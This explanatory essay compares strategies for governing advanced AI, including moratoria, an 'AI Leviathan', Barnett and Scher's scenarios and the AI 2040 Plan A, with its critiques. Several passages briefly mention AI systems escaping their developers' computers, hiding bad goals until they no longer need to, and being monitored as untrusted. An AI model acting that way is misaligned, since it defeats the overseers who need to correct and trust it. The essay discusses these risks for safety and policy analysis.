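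The first of Convergence Analysis's three theories is a moratorium, in which countries agree to stop AI development beyond some threshold for as long as necessary. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that people can get nearly all the benefits they want from systems below the threshold, and can raise the threshold later if they learn to build stronger systems safely. In Yudkowsky's version, a worldwide limit on the computing power used to train an AI falls over the years as training methods become more efficient. He wants governments to track every specialised chip and be willing to bomb a data centre that breaks the rules. A moratorium is secure and keeps options open while it lasts, but every country has military and economic reasons to break it.

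In the second theory, an "AI Leviathan" stops anyone else from building a rival. The Leviathan is a well-controlled AI system or an agency equipped with one. The first developer of transformative AI might set it up alone, or several developers might do so together. This would solve the enforcement problem, but a mistake in building it could be permanent. Samuel Hammond, who has written a series on the idea, wants humans to keep control of the Leviathan, but malicious or foolish people could then capture it.

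Convergence Analysis says the Leviathan isn't worth building if the first such AI is more likely to have bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed without it. But the chance of bad goals should be compared with the chance that a moratorium *fails*. Suppose the AI has a 30 per cent chance of having bad goals and a moratorium has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding. Under this rule, the Leviathan isn't worth building, even though it would work 70 per cent of the time if bad goals were its only problem, and a moratorium would fail 80 per cent of the time. A planner who is pessimistic about treaties therefore has more reason to consider a Leviathan than the rule suggests, though lock-in and abuse of power still count against it.

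The third theory, defensive acceleration, comes from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Governments and companies would speed up technologies that favour defence, such as cybersecurity and protection against pandemics, and hold back those that favour attack. In the end state, defence stays ahead indefinitely. This theory needs less central control than the other two. However, companies build what sells, whether or not it favours defence, and it is often unclear beforehand whether a technology will help attackers or defenders more. If governments must also slow down dangerous AI abroad, they face the same problem as with a moratorium. Convergence Analysis suspects that defensive acceleration works better as an addition to another theory than alone.

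### What the early nuclear plans got right

The moratorium and the Leviathan both have precedents from the first years of nuclear weapons. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949. Soon after Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed an international authority that alone would make the bombs, control all uranium and have enough troops to guard it. He thought America could use its temporary lead to impose disarmament on other countries, and that if this took one or two wars, they would be brief.

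Albert Einstein also wanted a world government, but rejected a preventive war. He argued that it would require a ground invasion of Europe and Asia, and that even victory would leave western Europe in ruins and require policing the Soviet Union for generations. Edward Teller, later known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, supported world government for a time and hoped Russia would eventually join. Niels Bohr had tried earlier to get the United States and the Soviet Union to coordinate. President Roosevelt was interested, but Bohr's meeting with Winston Churchill went badly and Roosevelt deferred to Churchill.

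Some of this was good planning. Russell saw that the American nuclear monopoly would be short, and that controlling the bombs meant controlling the uranium. Inspectors still rely on tracking nuclear material, and efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have largely succeeded since the Cold War, with North Korea as the main exception.

The planners were less reliable at predicting what would happen if nobody followed their plans. Russell wrote that either war or civilisation must end, and Einstein thought an arms race would inevitably lead to a war that destroyed civilisation. Neither prediction has come true, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although luck may have played a large part. If America had followed Russell's advice, it might have fought wars to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened so far. A planner who is certain that every alternative leads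 to catastrophe can justify almost any harm, which should worry anyone planning backward for AI.

The plans failed mainly because they described a final authority but no first step that each government would accept. The official American proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, had this problem too. The United States offered to give up its bombs once international control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first and refused to give up its veto over punishments.

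AI should be easier to restrain than nuclear weapons in one respect, because a government that expects to lose control of a superintelligence has a selfish reason not to build one. Nobody who built an atomic bomb had to fear that it would pursue its own goals. Most of the other differences make AI harder to restrain. AI is useful for almost everything and a thief can copy a finished system, whereas nuclear weapons have a single use, need a state's resources and are fairly visible to satellites and inspectors. Governments can control chips as they control uranium, but not forever, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous system needs.

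### Barnett and Scher's four scenarios

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes what each route requires in much more detail. Barnett and Scher, of MIRI's technical governance team, sorted about 400 research questions under four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. The table summarizes what each scenario needs for a good outcome and gives their ratings of the risks.

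| Scenario | What a good outcome requires | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries can detect and stop dangerous AI work everywhere, for decades if necessary | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | The United States keeps its lead, aligns a superintelligence and uses its power well | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Alignment is fairly easy, and strong defences, a treaty or one dominant power contains misuse | High | High | Medium | Medium |
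| Threat of Sabotage | Rivals can see and disrupt each other's projects before anyone gets too far ahead | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Light-Touch is roughly the present arrangement, in which private companies lead and governments seldom intervene. Barnett and Scher don't expect it to last, because governments will want more control once AI affects the balance of power. They also doubt that defensive acceleration can make it workable. Biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against, and threats of retaliation don't deter suicidal terrorists.

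Under Threat of Sabotage, countries hold back because they expect rivals to attack any project that goes too far, perhaps by corrupting its training data or cutting off its power. This requires an odd level of security, strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing the AI but weak enough for rival states to spy on the project and damage it. The arrangement may also become unstable as each side learns to block the other's methods. And it doesn't stop a country from building a misaligned AI for economic reasons if its rivals aren't alarmed.

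Barnett and Scher prefer a halt because they think that loss of control is the default result of building superintelligence soon and that solving alignment may take decades. People in a race have no time to notice unexpected problems, so they will solve only the easiest ones. But in 2025 Barnett and Scher saw too little political will for a halt, and they mainly asked for the *ability* to halt, which they call an Off Switch. This means having the laws, institutions and technical means to find and shut down dangerous projects around the world. Someone who doubts that AI will escape control might still want an Off Switch in case of terrorism or a dangerous leak.

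They divide a halt into three stages. In an emergency, governments first deal with the immediate danger, such as an AI that has copied itself out of its developer's computers. A pause of months or years follows, which the United States might begin alone if its lead is large enough. During the pause, countries build the inspection and enforcement system that a moratorium of decades would need. The moratorium ends when people have good reason to be confident that further development won't cause a catastrophe. Narrow AI, such as AI for medicine, could continue throughout.

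The ratings compare scenarios that have already come about, so they don't settle which one to attempt. A halt is rated low-risk on the assumption that it works. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" as a drawback, but this doesn't affect the risk ratings. A planner also needs to know what happens if an attempt fails. The Off Switch partly addresses this problem, since half-built monitoring would still be useful in other scenarios, but its design is unfinished, and Barnett and Scher count working it out among their most important questions.

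#### The national project as a chain

They also list seven ways a US National Project could fail, in rough chronological order. The list can be reversed into a chain of preconditions, which runs here from the end state to the present.

1. The United States uses its power to prevent dangerous AI everywhere and gives humanity time to reflect. Nobody inside the project seizes that power, and the necessary measures are politically acceptable.
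2. Before that, superintelligence gives the United States a decisive advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons.
3. The superintelligence is aligned, although its developers were in a hurry.
4. AI research keeps advancing that far, without running out of computing power or reaching the limits of present methods.
5. Meanwhile, no rival starts a war or sabotages the project.
6. Terrorists and hostile states don't get hold of the most dangerous systems.
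7. The United States starts with a lead and keeps it. Officials can work on this now by restricting chip exports, protecting AI companies from theft and measuring how far behind China is.

The project needs all seven conditions, so even if each had an 80 per cent chance and they were independent, it would succeed only about one time in five. Independence is a poor assumption, though. A long lead helps with alignment because developers can afford to slow down, but it also alarms rivals, who have more reason to attack before the lead becomes permanent. Improving the seventh condition may therefore make the third more likely and the fifth less likely.

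Barnett and Scher suggest two ways to make the chain less fragile. The project could aim for one specific strategic capability, which might only need an AI that is less intelligent than superintelligence and therefore safer. Or, if its leaders discover that alignment is too hard, they could redirect the project to enforcing a halt. The second option depends on the leaders noticing the danger in time and being willing to give up the advantage they have been working for.

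### What recurs in stories of success

A planner who doesn't know which scenario will occur can look for measures that help in several. In 2022 Hobbhahn and colleagues sketched six stories in which the arrival of transformative AI goes well. In the first, alignment is much easier than expected, which Convergence Analysis, in a later review of some of the stories, calls more of a hope than a plan. In the others, many technical and political safeguards work together, a stock market crash caused by an AI leads to strict regulation, the first powerful AI happens to be aligned, the United States and China cooperate, or a government project gets far enough ahead to take its time.

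Hobbhahn and colleagues then named the factors that would matter most in each story. Red teams, which attack a system to find its faults before others do, appear in three of the six, and no factor appears in more. Independent auditors, alignment tests, security clearances, domestic laws, international treaties and diplomacy each appear in two. The stories therefore have less in common than a planner might hope.

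Counting how many stories mention an intervention also treats the stories as equally likely, but Hobbhahn and colleagues considered several of them unlikely. For instance, they found the combination of many safeguards more plausible than easy alignment, which is a better reason to invest in auditors than the number of stories that mention them. The details of a story matter too. In the accident story, governments may well respond to a financial crash caused by an AI by restricting AI in finance, while leaving companies free to train ever larger models. The accident would then do little to prevent loss of control.

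### How timelines and difficulty change the choice

Barnett and Scher consider two earlier works most similar to their own. One of them, from 2024, compares three strategies. Under cooperative development, several companies and countries build AI under regulation and use it for defence. Under strategic advantage, one country or a small alliance tries to build transformative AI first. The third strategy is a global moratorium. The comparison varies the time until transformative AI arrives, from under five years to over twenty, and the difficulty of alignment, from problems that current methods can solve to ones that may have no solution.

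If AI is far off, cooperative development is the best plan however hard alignment is, because researchers can keep working and institutions can adapt. The closer AI is, the stronger the pressure to race and the less reliable cooperation becomes. Strategic advantage then looks better if alignment is moderately hard, since one well-run project might take more care than many competing ones. If alignment is nearly impossible, it makes no difference who wins the race, and only a moratorium helps unless AI is far off. A moratorium is also attractive when AI is extremely close, even if alignment is easy, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse.

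These results assume that all three strategies are feasible, which favors the moratorium because it is the hardest to bring about. The results still explain much of the disagreement between planners. Barnett and Scher expect alignment to be very hard and AI to come soon, the conditions under which a moratorium does best. Someone who thinks alignment is easy should lower their rating for loss of control in a national project, but has no particular reason to lower their rating for war.

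### One narrow path or several

*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, calls for a 20-year moratorium on building superintelligence and divides the work into three phases. In the first, Safety, countries pass laws and set up regulators to enforce the moratorium. In the second, Stability, they create international institutions so that these rules survive rivalry between states. In the third, Flourishing, scientists develop the understanding they need to build transformative AI that people can control. The order follows from reasoning backward, since the science takes time and countries will not wait for it unless they trust one another to do the same.

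The weak point is the start, when national rules have to hold without the treaty that is supposed to protect them. The first countries to adopt such rules therefore take the largest risk. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit group, proposes a treaty under which countries would pause AI development only when AI reaches specified dangerous abilities. Governments might sign that more readily, but it would work only if someone detected those abilities in time.

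In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, Michael Dickens (2026) objected generally to plans of this shape, which he calls depth-first. Each step depends on a condition, and the whole plan fails if any condition is false. His main example is Google's April 2025 safety plan, which he considers the best from any leading AI company. He listed eight of its conditions and left out many more.

A breadth-first plan has several actions that depend on different conditions. In Dickens's scheme, action X depends on condition A, action Y works even if A is false but depends on B, and action Z works even if both are false but depends on C. The plan still works if any two conditions fail. Google's plan is partly breadth-first, because it includes measures to keep a model from pursuing bad goals and others to limit the harm if those fail. Dickens considers Barnett and Scher's agenda the broadest published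 plan, since they look for a way to a good outcome from each of four starting scenarios. He thinks breadth matters most at the first branches, where most of the probability lies, so planners needn't work out every smaller branch.

His scheme works only if people can do X, Y and Z at the same time, and in governance they often can't. A country that races for strategic advantage gives others a reason to distrust the treaty it proposes later. A moratorium that only careful developers obey reduces their lead over careless ones. This damages both strategic advantage and defensive acceleration, and may be worse than no moratorium. Limits on chip exports help the United States stay ahead, but they also encourage China to make its own chips, which would lack any monitoring features a treaty might require. Better security at AI companies keeps systems away from terrorists, but it also hides them from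 the rival states that are supposed to be monitoring them. If two strategies would each have a 40 per cent chance alone, but pursuing both cuts each chance to 20 per cent, then the chance that at least one succeeds is only 36 per cent, even if they are independent, and a planner should choose one.

Convergence Analysis accepts this and prefers measures that support several theories of victory, such as raising public awareness of the risks and increasing governance organisations' capacity. If there are too few such measures, it would commit to one theory or a small compatible group. Barnett and Scher identify more specific overlaps. Protecting AI systems from theft, tracking chips, measuring other countries' progress and making emergency plans would all help both a national project and a halt.

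Pursuing several plans at once is therefore safest during preparation. A government can fund chip monitoring, emergency drills and research on defences together, and postpone mutually exclusive choices, such as starting a race. It can't postpone them indefinitely, because an Off Switch is useless once dangerous systems have spread too widely to shut down. Convergence Analysis also asks organisations to publish their theories of victory where appropriate, to reveal conflicts between them. The qualification "where appropriate" matters a great deal for governments, because a government that admits to keeping a national project in reserve may lose the treaty it is negotiating.

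## AI 2040: Plan A, a year-by-year plan to delay superintelligence

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, sets out its steps year by year, while most plans for governing AI put their steps in order but give few dates. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the new scenario has six authors, including Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee.

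In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI down and check each other's compliance, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's announcement, presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction, but calls it "plausible enough to aim for".

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, explains the scenario's ground rule in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). America makes only good decisions, while every other country acts in its own interest and cheats when it benefits from doing so. The authors meant China's behaviour to be believable, so a reader who thinks China would refuse the deal may have found a mistake in the scenario. Doubting that any American president would behave like this doesn't reveal a mistake, because the scenario assumes good American decisions from the start.

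### From the deal to the handover

| Year | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2028 | AI dominates the American presidential election. |
| 2029 | The United States and China make a deal. For about six months nobody does AI research that needs large amounts of computing power. |
| 2030 | The inspection system is ready. |
| 2031–2034 | Companies train stronger AI under a ceiling that both countries raise together. |
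| 2035–2039 | Development pauses at AI that matches the top human experts. Huge numbers of these systems work on alignment and other problems. |
| 2040 | People hand aligned AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards. |

*AI 2040: Plan A* also sketches four alternatives, which Buteau summarises in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. In Plan B, countries sabotage one another's AI projects; in Plan C, they slow down for a shorter time; in Plan D, they race; and in Plan S, they shut development down.

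Even with the slowdown, life changes faster than it ever has. The world economy grows by about 85 per cent in 2032–33, and countries later have to limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs. Everyone else lives on a "citizen's dividend", which rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. These numbers come from Plan A's economic model, and many readers found them hard to believe. The case for slowing down doesn't depend on them, since a government could follow the same steps in an economy that grew far less, but they are needed for the dividend, which is supposed to keep voters supporting the deal.

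### Four principles

Kokotajlo summarized the plan as four principles in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded on 27 and 28 July 2026.

The first is to buy time. The two countries forbid an intelligence explosion and allow progress closer to its historical pace. Kokotajlo expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps repeat some training with a different design. He also thinks an AI could hide its bad goals until it no longer needed to, so developers couldn't rely on finding and fixing each fault. He doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade by themselves, but thinks a billion trustworthy AIs working at a hundred times human speed might do it in a few years. While the pause lasts, companies keep these AIs in guarded data centres, where people and other AIs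 monitor them.

The second principle is total research transparency. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* divides data centres into two kinds. Inference data centres run finished models for customers, whose conversations can stay private. Research data centres train new models, and nearly everything that happens in them becomes public, including the code and the results of experiments. The trained models and some of the training data stay inside. Anyone may buy time on the machines and run experiments on the newest models.

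This would help people who want to build dangerous AI in secret. The authors expect about 67 per cent of advances in algorithms to leak to covert projects under total transparency. Under "filtered" transparency, in which inspectors from both countries see everything but publish only edited reports, they expect about 47 per cent to leak, because researchers go home with ideas in their heads. Reducing the figure to 14 per cent would require researchers to live on site and send nothing out. The authors call these very rough guesses and say they are not security experts.

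"AI 2040: Plan A" accepts the leaks because it treats bad regulation as the greater danger. If research stays secret, the only experts with up-to-date knowledge work for the companies that officials are trying to regulate. Publication also changes companies' incentives. Suppose a company could make its AI more capable by letting it reason in a form that people can't read. Today it has a reason to try this before a competitor does. If competitors could copy the method at once, the company would give up some safety and gain no lead. One drawback the paper lists is that a company that has to publish every embarrassing test may run fewer of them.

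The third principle is broad diffusion, which mostly follows from the first two. If research is slow and public, companies in many countries can catch up, and no president or chief executive controls the only advanced AI. Outsiders could also check the training records for signs that someone had trained a model to be secretly loyal to him. This end state is quite different from the safe autocracy that some plans for preventing extinction would permit.

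The fourth principle, reversibility, addresses a danger that the deal itself creates. The world keeps making chips during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed after some years, the race would resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power and go faster than if nobody had ever paused. AI 2040 therefore proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's new data centres. Each side could hold a kill switch for the other's data centres, or the data centres could be built in third countries, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. AI 2040 calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". Barnett and Scher's Threat of Sabotage scenario also relies on rivals being able to wreck each other's projects, but without permission.

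### Finding the chips

The plan depends on each country knowing where the other's chips are. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory. Most existing chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and sales records would help to locate the rest. When the scenario came out, Alexander gave the authors' estimate as 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The summary of Kokotajlo's interview a few weeks later puts about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power in large data centres that countries could declare.

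The authors then assume that China hides the remaining 1.5 per cent and uses it to build the most dangerous military AI it can. They calculate that this would take more than ten years to give China a decisive advantage. One reader asked why the secret project would need over a decade if the deal starts only about a year before superintelligence would have arrived. The main reason is a shortage of chips. In that branch of the scenario, the project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), while the world has 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses about half of them for AI research. Progress isn't proportional to computing power, so the project wouldn't be 200 times slower, but it would be much slower.

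A government might also try to train a model by linking ordinary devices. The authors estimate that training one leading model this way would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that China might just manage to enlist that many devices but could never do so secretly. The largest training run spread over many places so far was about 0.1 per cent of the scale of leading models, and it used specialised AI chips.

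The calculation about covert projects is less certain than the precision of its 98.5 figure suggests. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that many of its authors had different intuitions about the calculation and that they remain quite uncertain. The estimate also has to hold for years in which both chips and algorithms improve, so an amount of hardware that is harmless in 2030 may no longer be harmless in 2038.

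### How far the plan runs backward

The authors wrote the scenario forward from the world of 2026, following their forecast of an AI race for about three years and then asking what each actor would do next. But they chose where it ends, and several of its features make sense only given that ending.

The length of the delay is one of them. Alexander gives reasons not to delay much longer than a decade or two. Treaties tend not to last. The START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A covert project gets further the longer it runs. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a university's computers may one day be enough to train a dangerous AI, and inspectors couldn't find every computer that powerful. And while people wait for AI, they still face the risk of nuclear war and engineered plagues. The authors needed a delay long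 enough for alignment research and short enough for the deal to survive, and ten years meets both requirements.

The date matters less than the title suggests. Alexander says superintelligence follows the handover so quickly only for the sake of the story. If the trusted AIs of 2040 said they needed until 2100 to be sure, he would give them that long, because they could already prevent people from breaking the deal. If alignment is still unsolved in 2040, the pause continues. The end state is therefore a world with trustworthy AI that no small group controls. People still make policy, but they can no longer launch the missiles on their own.

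To get there, people need time with AIs that are clever enough to help with alignment but not to escape. That requires a limit on AI capabilities that both powers respect, and neither will respect it unless it can see inside the other's data centres. The authors discovered some of these requirements only when they tried to write the story.

### Scenario scrutiny

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* described the method behind Plan A in October 2025, while the plan was still being written. In scenario scrutiny, a policy's supporters write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At every step, they ask what happens next and whether each actor has already done everything that serves its interests. If they can't write such a story, the policy is probably flawed.

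The policy "Beat China to AGI" leaves open what the United States should do after it wins. If it wins by a year, the writer has to decide whether it attacks Chinese computers, sells China the technology, or just enjoys the economic growth until China catches up. Making AI companies legally liable for harm wouldn't help in a story where a company is a few weeks from losing control of its AI and a rival is two months behind, because no court would act in time. Liability might still do good in other stories, and the authors accept that a modest policy needn't solve the whole problem.

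Their most useful example is a mistake they made in their own planning. They wanted the United States and China to pause before either had an AI that could program better than any human. When they wrote this out, they realised a robust agreement would be much harder without equipment for checking what a data centre is doing, and much of this equipment did not exist. So they added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", named after the American crash programme for covid vaccines, to an earlier part of the story. They say this also changed which policies they wanted governments to adopt now.

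The authors noticed the gap by running the story forward, and filled it by working backward to ask what had to exist before the pause. Alexander thinks the equipment would take one or two years to get ready, so if the inspection system has to work by early 2030, somebody must fund its development by 2028 at the latest. According to the interview summary, the first hardware would cost under ten billion dollars, and each new data centre would cost between 0.1 and 1 per cent more. A government could afford that before deciding whether it wants a deal.

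The published scenario's second answer to the same problem is to begin with a cruder agreement. Inspectors can enforce a complete halt without looking at anyone's algorithms, because they only need to know where the chips are and to see that large research projects have stopped. This is why the six-month halt of 2029 comes before the more permissive system of the 2030s. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a sympathetic response, describes the sequence as a rushed stopgap that grows into a mature regime.

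A bad policy can still pass the test. A story follows a single path and doesn't show which details matter or how likely they are. Writing one can also make its author too confident, since people tend to find an outcome more probable once they have pictured it in detail. The authors acknowledge these weaknesses. A reader added that governments don't reliably follow their interests. He thought a personal insult from the Chinese leader could change American policy enormously without changing either country's incentives.

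### The authors' odds

The authors put the chance that Plan A or something like it happens at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe. Together, these estimates imply a chance of about 4 to 17 per cent that the world follows the plan and avoids total catastrophe. He recommends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse. If the race continues as it is, he thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI.

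A commenter writing as one of Plan A's authors gave two more estimates in the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's survey of reactions, *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*. The commenter gave a covert project about a 10 per cent chance of secretly reaching the level of top experts before 2040, and put the chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades by then at about 50 per cent.

That second figure is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's 15 per cent. If half of all deals break down, and every catastrophe follows a breakdown, then only 30 per cent of breakdowns end in catastrophe. A failed deal would have to leave the world much safer than no deal would. This is possible, because researchers would have had some extra years and reversibility would have helped. Alternatively, the 15 per cent may assume the deal holds, in which case the real risk after signing it is higher.

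### Who would agree to it

The simplest reason to reject the plan is that you don't expect superintelligence soon, and Mowshowitz thinks people with this view are right if their forecast is correct. Inspecting every large data centre for ten years would be a very large burden if it prevented something that wasn't going to happen anyway.

The most common complaint among people who share the forecast is that the authors assume the political will exists. One reader of the announcement noted that in the plan, American politicians have somehow come by 2028 to see AI as a race to superintelligence that they can discuss only together with China, while most politicians now treat the two as separate subjects. He also wondered why a government so worried about AI companies wouldn't simply take them over. Richard Ngo, who helped improve drafts of the plan, called it selectively optimistic and found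 it hard to tell which parts are aims and which are there for realism. Larsen pointed him to a supplement that separates them.

Mowshowitz's defence is that politics can change suddenly in a crisis. In January 2020 hardly anyone would have predicted that governments would soon close most shops and send out trillions of dollars. Alexander hopes for something similar, and quotes Milton Friedman's view that in a crisis, whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes what happens next. That is a good reason to write the plan, but it doesn't show that the crisis will come early enough, and the authors' own figure of 5 to 20 per cent suggests they don't count on it.

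*AI 2040: Plan A* argues that China has reason to consent to a deal because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts this. The American lead in AI models is perhaps eight months, and China leads in batteries, robots and electricity, so its leaders may see no need for one of the most invasive agreements in history. Kokotajlo conceded that the argument weakens if China catches up, but pointed out that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. His argument requires one side to fear losing and the other to fear winning. He thinks the leading country has grounds to fear winning, since the AI might escape its control or help a president become a dictator.

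The same essay complains that the deal has no rules for settling disputes. In the scenario's year 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban this and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other by phone before both countries ban it. The essay's author thinks neither country would give its rival the power to cripple its economy without knowing how they would try to settle disputes before using that power. Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to propose, would gladly adopt a better one, and still considered openness plus muddling through an improvement on the present. In an interview extract published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he compares the arrangement to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which hundreds of officials coordinated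 constantly even though the Soviets were spying on the atomic bomb project.

The comparison helps with daily business but not much with the threat of destruction. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect incoming missiles, but no signal that clear would show that a rival was about to set off an intelligence explosion. A leader would have to decide based on advice from experts who disagree, and might also be tempted to use the switch for some unrelated advantage. A government that depends less on AI than its rival would lose less if both sides lost their data centres.

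The plan also raises privacy concerns. Most AI work would run on machines that governments can inspect, and the plan bans new advanced models that people could run on their own computers. According to the critical essay, the guarantee that nobody stores a user's conversations covers at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while the limit for AI without that guarantee is 100 billion. Kokotajlo said that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban and with much more private use. He also argued that other plans leave people more exposed, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI. But the privacy rules are easy to remove, because the deal between the two governments requires their data centres to be open to each other but doesn't require their citizens' conversations to be private.

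### Ideas that escape

Several readers think somebody will probably discover within the decade how to build superintelligence with far fewer chips. They would restrict the publication of research, whereas Plan A requires research to be published. AI 2040 responds by making progress come mainly from computing power, which inspectors can count, and by having regulators slow the search for new algorithms. A defender of the plan added that perhaps 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on large experiments anyway. AI 2040 also expects companies to look less hard for methods they can't keep to themselves. This is doubtful, because researchers have often made and shared discoveries without hope of keeping them secret. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and other companies built their businesses on it.

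Regulators would also have to recognise dangerous advances. One reader imagined an Indian company that publishes a method for making its AI more pleasant to use. Academics soon suspect that the method also makes the AI smarter, but the standard tests don't show it. Meanwhile, the American agency is dealing with complaints about biased European models and an ocean data centre that harms fish.

Another reader objected that transparency can't be undone, because nobody can unpublish an algorithm. He argued that people this uncertain about which policy is right should prefer plans they can change later. The plan's fourth principle doesn't address this, because it makes data centres reversible but not the publication of ideas. The authors' best reply is that keeping algorithms secret from a determined state is extremely hard, so most of the leakage would happen anyway. By their own figures, filtering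 would stop only about 20 percentage points of it. Still, a government that began with filtered transparency would keep both options, since it could publish the rest later if regulation was going badly.

### Plan S

Some critics accept nearly all of Plan A's reasoning but conclude that countries should completely stop developing more capable AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafted by MIRI researchers, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and ban dangerous research, while people keep using the AI they have. A shutdown would avoid the riskiest part of Plan A, the years with millions or billions of AIs as able as the best human experts. One of Mowshowitz's readers thinks no regulation could keep that many AIs under control.

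The authors prefer Plan A because they don't expect a shutdown to last. They put the chance of breakdown at 50 per cent over about ten years, or nearly 7 per cent a year. At that rate, the 25-year shutdown that some supporters of Plan S want would have about an 18 per cent chance of lasting its full term. The rate for a shutdown might differ, though. A shutdown is easier to check than a rising ceiling and gives presidents fewer discoveries to quarrel over, but it produces no growing dividend to keep voters content.

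In AI 2040's version of Plan S, factories keep making chips during the halt, so if the halt failed, the race that followed would be faster. A reader suggested that the deal should instead dismantle the chip industry, including the machines that print the finest circuits, since a new factory is much easier to notice than a new algorithm. The AI 2040 team replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about a secret project with 100,000 chips. Such a project would matter little in Plan A, where AI is abundant, but might give its owner a decisive lead if everyone else had stopped.

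The choice therefore depends mostly on how long a halt would hold and whether people can safely get useful work out of AIs at the level of top experts. Nobody has measured either. Preparation for the two plans is much the same, since both need inspectors, a register of chips, and a first agreement between Washington and Beijing.

### The dialogue of September 2026

By his interview in July, Kokotajlo had changed his mind about that first agreement, and he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese developers rely heavily on American advances, so he expects an American slowdown to slow China too. He suggests, for example, that companies spend 80 per cent of their computing power on serving customers and only 20 per cent on research. The plan could then begin without China's consent, though its later steps would still need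 it.

Two months later the governments did begin to talk. On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The next exchange is due by November.

This meets one of Plan A's preconditions and part of another. The two governments have a standing reason to talk about advanced AI, which a deal in 2029 would need. An incident channel could also help prevent the worst misunderstandings, such as one side mistaking an accident for an attack. But the governments have only partly agreed on what the problem is. The Chinese statement, covered in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (The Express Tribune, September 2026), uses the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

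A dialogue and an incident channel don't show either government where the other's chips are, limit what companies may train, or produce the verification equipment. Either country could start paying for that equipment now without the other's permission.

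## Planning forward from present AI systems

The companies that build AI mostly plan forward. They look at what the newest model can do, estimate what the next one will be able to do, and prepare for that. By contrast, a government is planning backward if it pays for verification equipment now because a deal in 2029 would need it.

The best argument for planning forward is that planners find out quickly when they are wrong. An engineer who tries a safeguard on this year's model learns within weeks whether it works, and can change it before the next model arrives. Somebody who works back from 2040 may spend years on a step that turns out to be unnecessary. The engineer can be badly wrong about 2040 without doing much harm, as long as she sees the next few steps clearly and no mistake along the way is fatal.

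### Google DeepMind's assumptions

The safety plan Dickens rated the best from any leading AI company is a forward plan. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google DeepMind plans to keep AI from seriously harming humanity. For most risks, Shah and colleagues think a developer should release a technology in stages, watch for problems and fix them. This approach doesn't work for a harm so large that nobody gets a second try. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, for example, had to rule out by calculation that a nuclear weapon would ignite the atmosphere. But precautions against a distant danger rest on thin evidence and may be useless or harmful. Shah and colleagues therefore prepare for dangers from abilities they can already foresee, and defer the rest until they know more.

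They make five assumptions.

1. Developers will keep building AI in the present way, with more computing power, more data and better algorithms.
2. AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level.
3. Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible.
4. Progress may speed up sharply once AI does much of the research on AI.
5. General abilities grow fairly smoothly as developers put in more computing power, data and research effort.

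Shah and colleagues want safeguards that a company could quickly add to the way it trains models today, because powerful AI may arrive soon and be built with present methods. They leave more theoretical work, such as MIRI's research on agents, to people with longer horizons. AI may surpass its supervisors, so they want AI to help with the supervision, for example by having two copies of a model debate each other's answers. In case the training fails, they would also restrict the model's access and monitor what it does, as a company would with an employee it doesn't trust.

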